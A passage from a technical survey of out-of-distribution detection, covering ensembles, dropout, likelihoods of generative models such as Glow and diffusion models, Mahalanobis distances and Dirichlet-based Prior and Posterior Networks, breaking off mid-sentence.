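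Suppose one network's score averages 1 on ID inputs and 0 on OOD inputs, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is 76%. If five such networks make independent errors, the average of their scores has an AUROC of 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the AUROC of the average is only 78%.

On this account, differences between members help the ensemble because they make the members' errors less correlated. But how much the members differ on a particular input doesn't necessarily indicate whether that input is OOD. This would explain how an ensemble can improve on a single network while its disagreement score does worse.

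It also suggests averaging whichever score works best for a single network, and Xia and Bouganis report that averaging energy over the ensemble members improved detection further. Rubinstein and colleagues' results only partly support this, since averaged energy was better than predictive entropy on iNaturalist but slightly worse on OpenImage-O.

Results on small images are consistent with a moderate correlation between errors. Laurent and colleagues used averaged softmax confidence, with SVHN as OOD data, and ran each experiment five times. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

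| Training data | Network design | One network | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

The gains are between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, but they can matter more at a particular threshold. For example, FPR95 fell from 33.8% to 18.0% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

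These results also help answer the question in the title of *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). If an ensemble is just a stronger detector, a single larger network might do as well with fewer resources. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet-50 did slightly better than four smaller ResNet-18 networks (91.9% against 91.3%), with about half as many weights in total. On CIFAR-100, the four small networks were clearly better (82.4% against 77.9%), and the larger network did worse than even a single small one. Ovadia and colleagues also found no benefit from larger single networks on distorted images. A larger network can sometimes replace an ensemble, but these comparisons don't support it as a general rule.

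### Is dropout a Bayesian method?

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights. Training data updates the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani presented MC dropout as a way to approximate it, with each random choice of switched-off units counting as one draw of the weights.

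Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that Monte Carlo dropout approximates the Bayesian posterior. Any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, but researchers often fix the dropout rate before training. The network then drops the same share of its units however much data it is trained on, although the posterior should narrow as the data grows. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

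Monte Carlo dropout has a reasonable defence, since the remaining weights do depend on the data, and training with dropout adjusts them so that predictions for familiar inputs change little when units are missing. Tuning the dropout rate also weakens the objection, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried rates from 5% to 20% and chose the model that best predicted held-out ID data. The disagreement among its predictions still detected OOD images at almost chance level, so tuning may strengthen the theoretical case for dropout without making the score useful.

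Researchers also disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, whereas Ulmer and Cinà count both ensembles and dropout as Bayesian averaging. Laurent and colleagues describe ensembles as a coarse but effective approximation to the posterior.

Whether a method counts as Bayesian matters little for OOD detection. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging gives no guarantee on data from a different distribution. Its uncertainty depends on the prior, which people usually choose for convenience. With a poor prior, every plausible set of weights can produce a confident but wrong prediction for the same unfamiliar input.

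### What happens far from the training data

An ideal score would keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà argue that none of the scores above can do this for ReLU classifiers. They extend the previous section's argument about single networks, but increase only one feature instead of scaling all features together. This suits tabular data, such as medical records, where one measurement may be far outside its usual range.

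1. As the feature grows, every logit eventually changes at a constant rate, as in the earlier proof. If none of these rates is zero, the softmax probabilities level off.
2. The same thing happens in every network of an ensemble and for every fixed choice of dropped units. Each prediction settles to a fixed list of probabilities.
3. Averaged confidence, entropy, variance and mutual information depend only on these lists, so they settle to fixed values too.

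The scores therefore can't distinguish a faraway input from one a thousand times farther away. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs when the conditions of their proof hold. They illustrate this with synthetic data, on which a classifier's certainty is constant across large open areas beyond the training points.

The fixed uncertainty values are easy to calculate for an ensemble of five because, far from the data, each network usually becomes certain of one class. Each network's entropy is then zero, so mutual information equals predictive entropy.

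| How the five networks vote | Predictive entropy = mutual information |
|---|---|
| All for one class | 0 |
| Four for one class, one for another | 0.500 |
| Three for one class, two for another | 0.673 |
| All for different classes | 1.609 |

An input looks as familiar as possible if all five networks vote for the same class, but it may look less familiar than almost all of the ID data if their votes are split. The proof shows that the score stops changing, but not that it stops at a low value, so Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion is best read as the absence of a guarantee.

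Elflein's Fashion-MNIST ensemble had a high AUC-PR on the out-of-range set, presumably because its five networks chose different classes for most of the unscaled images. Those choices depend on the random starting weights, so another five networks might have agreed more often and done much worse.

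## Likelihood of the raw input

Softmax confidence, energy and ensemble disagreement all come from a classifier, which learns only to tell its classes apart. A generative model learns the distribution of the training images, usually without labels, and can compute how likely a new image is under that distribution. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using low likelihood as a warning. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, and because the total probability is always one, it must lower the likelihood of other inputs. An input with low likelihood should therefore resemble few of the training images, which is a good reason to distrust a classifier's answer for it.

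### How a generative model assigns a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a reversible neural network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the lists for the training images look like draws from a simple distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how likely z is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if f doubles a single number, an interval of width 0.1 around x becomes an interval of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

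Computing the determinant takes a lot of computation for an arbitrary network. Glow, a widely used flow for images, avoids this with layers that leave half of the values unchanged and use them to calculate a shift and a scale for the other half. The volume term is then mostly a sum of the logarithms of these scales.

Other generative models obtain a likelihood differently. PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ go through an image pixel by pixel, predict each value from the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and estimates the likelihood from how well it can rebuild the image.

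Researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values.

### House numbers more likely than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on each of two datasets and found that each model assigned a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar dataset than to the one it was trained on.

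| Training data | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits for a whole image, so the density of an average SVHN house number is roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lies higher, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. PixelCNN and a VAE also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

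When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of the formula, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher. They then built a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood. They traced the gap in this simpler flow to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

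A plain Gaussian shows how lower variance can raise likelihood. Suppose a standard Gaussian is fitted to data with 3,072 dimensions, then tested on data with the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average log-likelihood of the test data is higher by 0.54 bits per dimension because the data lies closer to the peak. Data with a larger spread has a lower likelihood, which would explain why the effect occurs in only one direction.

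### Simple images get the highest likelihoods

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared twelve datasets, including uniform noise and constant images of one random colour. Unlike Elflein's versions, both stay within the valid pixel range.

A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihood to constant images, at 0.25 bits per dimension, followed by SVHN at 1.19, CIFAR-10 test images at 2.21, street signs at 2.51 and noise at 8.22. Giving all 256 pixel values equal probability would result in exactly 8 bits, so the trained model assigned noise a slightly lower likelihood than uniform guessing would. Likelihood therefore detects noise perfectly but almost completely fails to detect constant images.

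To test whether simplicity causes this, Serrà and colleagues ran the original version of Elflein's smoothed-noise experiment, averaging noise over blocks from 1 to 32 pixels across. (Elflein describes it as taking the maximum of each block, but the paper by Serrà and colleagues specifies averages.) As the blocks grew, the log-likelihood rose step by step from that of noise to that of constant images. Because only the block size changed, they conclude that complexity plays a major role.

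But averaging also removes contrast. The standard deviation of uniformly random pixel values is about 74 on the scale from 0 to 255, and it falls to 18 with 4×4 blocks and to about 2 with 32×32 blocks. The images become both simpler and closer to mid-grey, so the experiment doesn't separate the complexity explanation from the variance explanation.

File sizes provide better evidence for complexity. Lossless compression makes an image file smaller without losing any information, and simpler images produce smaller files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compression format (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF). For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, it was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78.

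### Subtracting the file size

Serrà and colleagues use this relationship to correct the likelihood. Let L(x) be the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension. Their score, which is higher for less familiar images, is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per dimension. The derivation treats the compressor as a second probability model:

1. A good code gives short files to probable inputs, so a file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The compressor's log-probability is therefore −L(x) per dimension.
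2. Call the trained model M and the compressor M₀, and assume before seeing the image that either is equally likely to have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the compressor are p(x | M₀) / p(x | M).
3. Taking the logarithm gives log₂ p(x | M₀) − log₂ p(x | M). Per dimension this is −L(x) − log₂ p(x), which is S(x).

Suppose a photograph similar to the training data needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the flow and 4.5 as a compressed file. S is then −1, so the flow encodes the photograph more compactly than the compressor does. A grey square might need 0.3 bits under the flow but only 0.05 as a file. Its S is 0.25, so it looks unfamiliar despite its high likelihood. The score also fits the Neyman–Pearson argument that the best way to rank inputs is by the OOD density divided by the ID density. Here the compressor provides a general-purpose guess at the OOD density.

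The table shows AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF files for the corrected score.

| OOD set | Likelihood, Glow | File size alone | Corrected, Glow | Corrected, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 7.7 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 73.6 | 53.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 62.1 | 41.4 | 86.3 | 77.6 |
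| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 58.9 |
| Street signs | 60.9 | 35.6 | 93.1 | 87.0 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 images | 56.4 | – | 61.8 | 51.4 |

The correction completely fixes detection of constant images and keeps the perfect result on noise. It is much weaker on photographs of similar objects. With PixelCNN++, detection of CIFAR-100 remains close to chance, and the score on Tiny ImageNet falls from 64.2% with plain likelihood to 58.9%. Some of these images show the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, as Serrà and colleagues point out, so no detector should reach 100%.

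Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ID group, and Glow's corrected score separates even unseen CIFAR-10 images from them with an AUROC of 61.8% (last row). The 73.6% on CIFAR-100 therefore overstates how well the score detects OOD images, because part of it comes from distinguishing training images from unseen ones.

Results also depend on the file format. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, AUROC on MNIST digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues suggest that larger models also help, and report that AUROC on SVHN rose from 78.3% to 95.0% when they doubled the number of steps in each block of Glow. That comparison is supposed to use PNG throughout, but the figures for the largest model are identical to its FLIF results. Elsewhere, the paper gives that model's PNG result as 78.7%, so the apparent gain probably comes from the change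 of format.

### Flows and energy-based models on non-natural inputs

Elflein and colleagues tested whether energy-based models avoid the problem. These models derive their density from an energy, so the network doesn't have to be reversible and can discard irrelevant detail. They trained these models without labels in three ways:

- Contrastive divergence draws samples from the model, then lowers the energy of the training data and raises the energy of the samples.
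- VERA does much the same, but trains a second network to produce the samples.
- Sliced score matching fits only the slope of the log-density at the training points and needs no samples.

Here are the AUC-PR scores, in percent, for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD set | Flow (Glow) | Contrastive divergence | Sliced score matching | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30.87 | 58.75 | 47.24 | 31.51 |
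| Noise | 83.65 | 100.00 | 70.28 | 100.00 |
| Out-of-range SVHN | 100.00 | 58.41 | 68.57 | 63.48 |
| Ordinary SVHN | 31.58 | 60.72 | 45.75 | 37.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.34 | 50.51 | 53.82 | 55.95 |

The flow's AUC-PR on constant images is almost exactly the lowest possible for groups of equal size, so it gave nearly all of them higher likelihoods than the photographs. It did almost as badly on images of house numbers, but rejected such images perfectly when their pixel values were 255 times larger. A Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, which helps a flow with a Gaussian base reject distant inputs, but the flow has no similar safeguard against smooth images with pixel values in the normal range.

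On tabular data, the flow scored between 99.9% and 100% on both constant and noise inputs. The features are separate measurements, and nothing makes neighbouring columns similar, so a row with the same value in every column is unusual. A constant image, however, is an extreme case of the smoothness found in photographs. The flow trained on Fashion-MNIST fell in between, scoring 71.07% on constants and 98.04% on noise.

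Averaged over all datasets, contrastive divergence gave an AUC-PR 11.9% higher than the flow's in relative terms, VERA 4.3% higher and sliced score matching 4.3% lower. Elflein and colleagues conclude that the freedom to discard detail matters little by itself. As further support, they found that a flow that first reduces CIFAR-10 images to 128 numbers was no better overall than an ordinary flow.

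### The effect of adding labels

In a second experiment the energy-based models also learned to classify. Their training maximised

log p(x) + γ · log p(y | x)

where y is the label and γ sets the weight of the classification part. This is the experiment in which labels improved AUC-PR by 29.61% on natural sets and lowered it by 11.74% on non-natural ones. The next table gives plain averages of the published relative changes over the four training datasets, which differ slightly from those overall figures.

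| Training method | Natural sets (%) | Non-natural sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | +17.0 | −1.3 |
| Sliced score matching | +26.5 | −27.7 |
| VERA | +33.9 | −4.8 |

Sliced score matching accounts for most of the poor performance on non-natural sets. A likely reason is that the density grows far from the data, which the classification part does nothing to prevent. Contrastive divergence and VERA partly correct this because they draw samples where the model's density is too high, and training then lowers it there. Sliced score matching uses only the training points, so it would not correct high density elsewhere. Negative weights in the last layer removed most of the problem for sliced score matching.

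Large gains and losses partly cancel out in the averages. For VERA on CIFAR-10, AUC-PR on non-natural sets fell by only 3% on average, but it fell from 100% to 45.32% on noise and rose from 63.48% to 92.10% on out-of-range data.

The benefit on natural datasets seems to come from features that are less sensitive to smoothness. Elflein and colleagues repeated the block-averaging experiment and found that models trained without labels assigned smoother noise a higher density, while smoothness made no visible difference for a model trained with labels. They also altered clothing pictures step by step to increase their likelihood. The garments became almost impossible to tell apart under the model trained without labels, but mostly remained recognisable under the one trained with labels.

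Elflein and colleagues added narrow layers to force the network to compress its features, with less certain results. They report gains of 15% to 20% on the natural sets for CIFAR-10, but the detailed scores in their appendix for the same layer width show average changes between −2% and +2%. Fitting the density to a trained classifier's features instead of raw pixels helped far more.

### Why likelihood favours simple images

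Several researchers attribute the high likelihood of simple images to low-level features. In nearly all photographs, a pixel resembles its neighbours. A model that learns this from CIFAR-10 can also predict most of the pixels in a photograph of a house number, and even more of those in an image of a plain surface. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, find in many earlier proposals the idea that local detail dominates the likelihood, while the content that distinguishes datasets contributes little. This explanation is compatible with that of Serrà and colleagues and offers a cause for the pattern they measured.

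Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) provide the strongest support in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network and compared the rankings. They then retrained Glow on a single complex photograph. The new ranking still correlated with the original at 0.84 to 0.89, and simple images remained at the top. The preference for simple images therefore can't depend on having many of them in the training data.

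Typicality is a different kind of explanation. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away, so the most likely point is unlike a typical sample. By analogy, a constant image can have a very high likelihood under a good model that would almost never generate one. An unusually high likelihood would then be as much a reason to suspect that an input is out-of-distribution as an unusually low one.

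*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by four of the researchers who had reported the SVHN result, turns this into a test. It flags a batch of inputs if their average log-likelihood is too far above or below the average on the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Serrà and colleagues list the 42% among AUROC values, where it looks worse than guessing, but it is a detection rate with 1% false alarms, which is far better than guessing.

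Needing batches is a limitation because a classifier often has to judge one input at a time. Serrà and colleagues tried the same two-sided idea on single images with Glow. AUROC was 96.3% on constant images and 84.5% on SVHN, but 57.6% on CIFAR-100 and 45.8% on faces. Typicality explains why an input with high likelihood may still be unfamiliar, but a test based on likelihood alone can't separate datasets whose likelihoods overlap.

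Another objection is that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is constant, but the density of its square is highest near 0, even though the square contains the same information. Re-encoding images can likewise change which ones have the lowest density, even though the images and how often they occur stay the same. Nalisnick and colleagues note the underlying point that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability.

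This is a good reason not to treat density as an absolute measure of familiarity, but it can't be the whole explanation. PixelCNN++ assigns true probabilities to images in which each value is one of 256, and re-encoding doesn't change those probabilities, yet it still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10 almost as consistently as Glow does. The objection also doesn't apply to a ratio of two densities, because the change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. This favours corrections like the one by Serrà and colleagues, provided the second model is sensible.

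Lu and colleagues dispute that a compression correction removes the bias. After they applied one to Glow, it still ranked CIFAR-10 images almost in order of JPEG file size, smallest first (correlation 0.96). But their test is weak evidence, because JPEG discards detail, whereas Serrà and colleagues require lossless files so that the correction's two terms measure the same thing. Lu and colleagues also define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file size. If they added that quantity to the log-density, as their label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, they would have strengthened the bias.

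### Diffusion models and rectified flow

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, show the same bias toward simple images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels, and its total prediction error gives a bound on the likelihood. Goodier and Campbell found that the bias comes largely from the lowest noise levels. A little noise is easier to spot on a plain background than in a detailed texture, so simple images produce smaller errors even when they are unlike the training images.

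They correct for this by comparing the error at low noise levels with the error over all levels. The correction raised AUROC from 78.4% to 100% for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, and from 94.1% to 96.4% for one trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The uncorrected 94.1% is puzzling because their plots show smaller errors for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 at all noise levels, which should give an AUROC below 50%. They may have reversed the direction of the score for this pair.

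Lu and colleagues provide independent evidence from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.76 with simplicity, as measured by JPEG size, and 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++. Of the networks they tested, only DINOv2, which learns image features without labels and doesn't generate images, gave a ranking that had almost no correlation with those of the generative models. They attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10, which is far below what DINOv2 was built for.

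Rectified flow, the method behind generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, moves noise towards images along nearly straight paths. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) computed a rectified flow model's likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images outside its training data. The images with the highest likelihood are plain and compress well, while those with the lowest are detailed. The paper shows this only with sample images from one dataset, so it is still unclear how badly rectified flow fails on constant images or SVHN.

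Ordinary flows also still have this problem. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order by disturbing each input before the flow evaluates it, more strongly the less the input resembles stored ID examples. The extra randomness makes unfamiliar inputs more complex, which lowers their likelihood. The method works even when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image. In that case, the information about what is familiar must come from the comparison with the stored examples, and the flow contributes little more than its bias towards simplicity.

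## Density and Dirichlet scores on learned features

A classifier's features are the numbers it computes just before the logits, usually a few hundred or a few thousand per image. Training with labels favours features that separate the classes, so they lack much of the smooth local detail that dominates the likelihood of a raw image. They also have fewer dimensions than the image, which makes their density easier to estimate.

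Elflein and colleagues trained energy-based models on the features of an ordinary classifier instead of on the images. This raised AUC-PR by an average of 53.65% on natural datasets and 10.98% on non-natural ones. The table gives the relative changes in percent.

| Training method | ID data | Natural sets | Non-natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | CIFAR-10 | +48.60 | +3.37 |
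| Contrastive divergence | Fashion-MNIST | +95.79 | −13.52 |
| Sliced score matching | CIFAR-10 | +53.84 | −2.31 |
| Sliced score matching | Fashion-MNIST | +58.40 | +59.59 |
| VERA | CIFAR-10 | +50.16 | +16.97 |
| VERA | Fashion-MNIST | +15.12 | +1.80 |

Results on natural sets improved in all six cases. The average gain on non-natural sets depends heavily on one case, a gain of 59.59%, and would be only 1.3% without it. Learned features make a density more sensitive to content, but they don't ensure that it decreases far from the data. Two of Elflein's feature-based models, for example, failed completely on out-of-range images.

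### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed as an OOD score in 2018, treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest one. It works with any classifier that someone has already trained, and it needs no outliers. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give this procedure:

1. Run every training image x through the classifier and record its feature vector φ(x).
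2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each vector, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
4. For a test image, compute the distance to each class mean: d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
5. Take the smallest of these distances. The larger it is, the less familiar the image.

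Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the class mean by 2 in the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, because that feature normally varies very little. If the classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the log-density of class c is a constant minus half of d_c(x), so the distance is a density score.

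The score's quality varies a lot between classifiers. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers on NINCO, the cleaned OOD set for ImageNet. The network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with only 31.3% for the one with 84.5% accuracy.

They trace the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were Gaussian, the vectors of a class would have nearly the same length, because random variations largely average out over many dimensions. In the network with the poor result, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD.

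With 1,024 features, the average distance from a training image to its own class mean is 1,024, because Σ scales the variation to an average of one per dimension. If the all-zero feature vector were at a distance of 400 from some class mean, an image with all-zero features would look more familiar than a typical training image, even if no training image had features like that.

Constant images are especially likely to cause this error. Müller and Hein found that images with little variation in colour often produce weak activations, and therefore short feature vectors. This explains why the Mahalanobis distance failed many of the unit tests with black or single-colour images.

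### Mahalanobis++ and the relative distance

As a remedy, Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On NINCO, this reduced the FPR95 of the more accurate transformer from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also removed all the unit-test failures in the three networks shown here.

| Network | Failed unit tests, original distance | Failed unit tests, Mahalanobis++ |
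|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| ViT-CLIP | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The division lowered FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% on average across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five natural OOD sets. For three classifiers, it raised FPR95 by two or three percentage points. Two of those had feature lengths that already behaved much as a Gaussian model predicts, so the division had little to correct.

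Discarding the feature vector's length may make inputs far from the data harder to detect. In a ReLU network, as an input moves outward along a straight line, its features eventually change at a constant rate. If they grow, the original Mahalanobis distance grows without limit, but the feature vector's direction converges, and so does the Mahalanobis++ score. The score's limit could be high or low, as with an ensemble. Müller and Hein tested only valid images, so their results don't show how the method handles out-of-range inputs.

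The relative Mahalanobis distance is the original distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. Like the file-size correction for raw likelihoods, it compares two densities. Ren and colleagues proposed it for OOD images close to the training data. Over the same 44 classifiers, its average FPR95 was 41.8%, slightly better than the original distance. Normalising the features lowered this to 38.9%, which is still worse than Mahalanobis++.

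### More flexible densities

Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes is a strong assumption. Mukhoti and colleagues (2023) instead fit a separate Gaussian to the features of each class and add the densities, weighted by class size. They use this total density for epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Their method also changes how the classifier is trained, and Müller and Hein note that attempts to apply such mixtures to existing ImageNet classifiers have failed. A likely reason is lack of data, since a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has more than 500,000 distinct entries and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

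Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the shared covariance and learn a correction to the Gaussian density q(z) of a feature vector z:

p(z) ∝ exp(−E(z)) · q(z)

E is a small neural network trained on features instead of images, using a method similar to contrastive divergence. A penalty on large values keeps the correction from overwhelming the Gaussians.

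The next table gives FPR95 in percent, with normalised features throughout. The near sets are Tiny ImageNet and the CIFAR dataset not used as ID data, and the far sets are Textures and SVHN. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance to the closest training features and assumes no particular shape for the classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
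| Nearest neighbours | 42.3 | 16.7 | 78.5 | 47.7 |
| Gaussians only | 51.8 | 7.0 | 84.2 | 28.3 |
| Learned energy only | 44.5 | 15.7 | 80.9 | 63.0 |
| Gaussians with correction | 47.5 | 8.7 | 82.9 | 27.0 |

The Gaussians are best or nearly best on the far sets and worst on the near ones. A Gaussian density falls steadily in every direction, which helps with distant features, but its simple shape fits the edges of a class poorly. The correction makes up part of the shortfall on the near sets. On CIFAR-100, removing the Gaussians more than doubled FPR95 on the far sets, so the learned energy alone evidently didn't rise reliably away from the data.

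### The Dirichlet distribution as a count of observations

A density score measures familiarity but doesn't give class probabilities. Several methods combine the two by predicting a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. For k classes it has k positive parameters, α₁ to αₖ, and each can be read as a number of observations of that class, some of them imagined. If α₀ is their sum, then

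expected probability of class c = α_c / α₀

variance of that probability = α_c(α₀ − α_c) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

With one imagined cat and one imagined dog, every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Observing eight cats changes the parameters from (1, 1) to (9, 1).

| Parameters (cat, dog) | Expected probability of "cat" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% | 29% |
| (50, 50) | 50% | 5% |
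| (9, 1) | 90% | 9% |

Unlike softmax probabilities, a Dirichlet distribution can in principle distinguish the blurred dog from the bird in the earlier example. The dog should get parameters something like (50, 50), meaning a lot of evidence for an even split, and the bird should get (1, 1), meaning no evidence. The sum of the parameters, α₀, can therefore serve as an OOD score.

### Prior Networks and training on outliers

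Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, train one network to output the Dirichlet parameters directly, usually as α_c = exp(z_c), where z_c is the logit of class c. The expected class probabilities then equal the softmax probabilities. α₀ is the sum of the exponentiated logits, so energy equals −ln α₀, and ordinary training determines neither.

A Prior Network therefore needs explicit targets for α₀. The target might be (101, 1) for a photograph of a cat, and it is (1, 1) for an outlier. Training reduces the difference between the target and predicted distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

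The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and this matters for ambiguous images. If similar images are labeled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the original order fits one Dirichlet distribution to two sharp peaks. This requires a low α₀, which makes an ambiguous ID image look unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales avoided this in 2019 by reversing the order.

The need for outliers is harder to avoid. Charpentier and colleagues trained the reversed version on MNIST digits, with either uniform noise or Fashion-MNIST clothing as outliers. The table shows AUC-PR in percent, using α₀ as the score. Given the group sizes estimated earlier, chance is about 17% and the minimum is about 9%.

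| OOD set | Trained with noise | Trained with clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 72.18 | 100.0 |
| Japanese characters | 53.76 | 78.07 |
| Out-of-range clothing | 8.96 | 87.49 |
| Out-of-range characters | 8.94 | 9.08 |

Training on clothing gave perfect detection of clothing and also improved detection of normally scaled Japanese characters, which the network had never seen. But it rejected most unscaled clothing and accepted nearly all the unscaled characters. The network had apparently learned to recognize clothing, even at the wrong scale, but not to treat large pixel values as unfamiliar.

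Other ways of training on outliers have the same limit. Liu and colleagues' method adds a penalty to the classification loss, with chosen limits m_in and m_out on the energy E:

for ID inputs: max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

for outliers: max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The penalty is zero once ID inputs have energy below m_in and outliers have energy above m_out. It does not constrain the energy of inputs that resemble neither group. This is consistent with the energy score's complete failure on out-of-range images in Elflein's Fashion-MNIST tests, where the training outliers were noise. Outlier exposure with the same noise did almost as badly, with an AUC-PR of 32.65%. A Prior Network reached 71.12%, which is better than chance but far from the perfect result that such extreme inputs should allow.

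### The Posterior Network

Charpentier and colleagues designed the Posterior Network to get its Dirichlet parameters without outliers. It estimates how much of the training data lies near an input, in five steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers z, six by default.
2. A separate normalizing flow for each class c gives the density p(z | c). The flows are small, with about 80 parameters per class.
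3. Multiply each density by the number of training examples in the class, N_c, to get an imagined count β_c = N_c · p(z | c).
4. Add a prior count of one: α_c = 1 + β_c.
5. Predict class c with probability α_c / α₀, and use either the highest probability or α₀ itself as the OOD score.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 cats and 500 dogs.

| Input | Density under "cat" | Density under "dog" | Parameters (cat, dog) | Probability of "cat" | α₀ |
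|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.05 | 0.0002 | (51, 1.1) | 97.9% | 52.1 |
| Cat or dog | 0.02 | 0.04 | (21, 21) | 50% | 42 |
| Bird | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | (1.001, 1.001) | 50% | 2.002 |

The flows limit the total evidence. Each density integrates to one, so the imagined counts for cats add up to 1,000 over the whole space of z, and high density around the training examples requires low density elsewhere. A Prior Network has no such limit, so its α₀ can be arbitrarily large anywhere.

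Training adjusts the encoder and the flows together. For an input with the correct class y, the loss is

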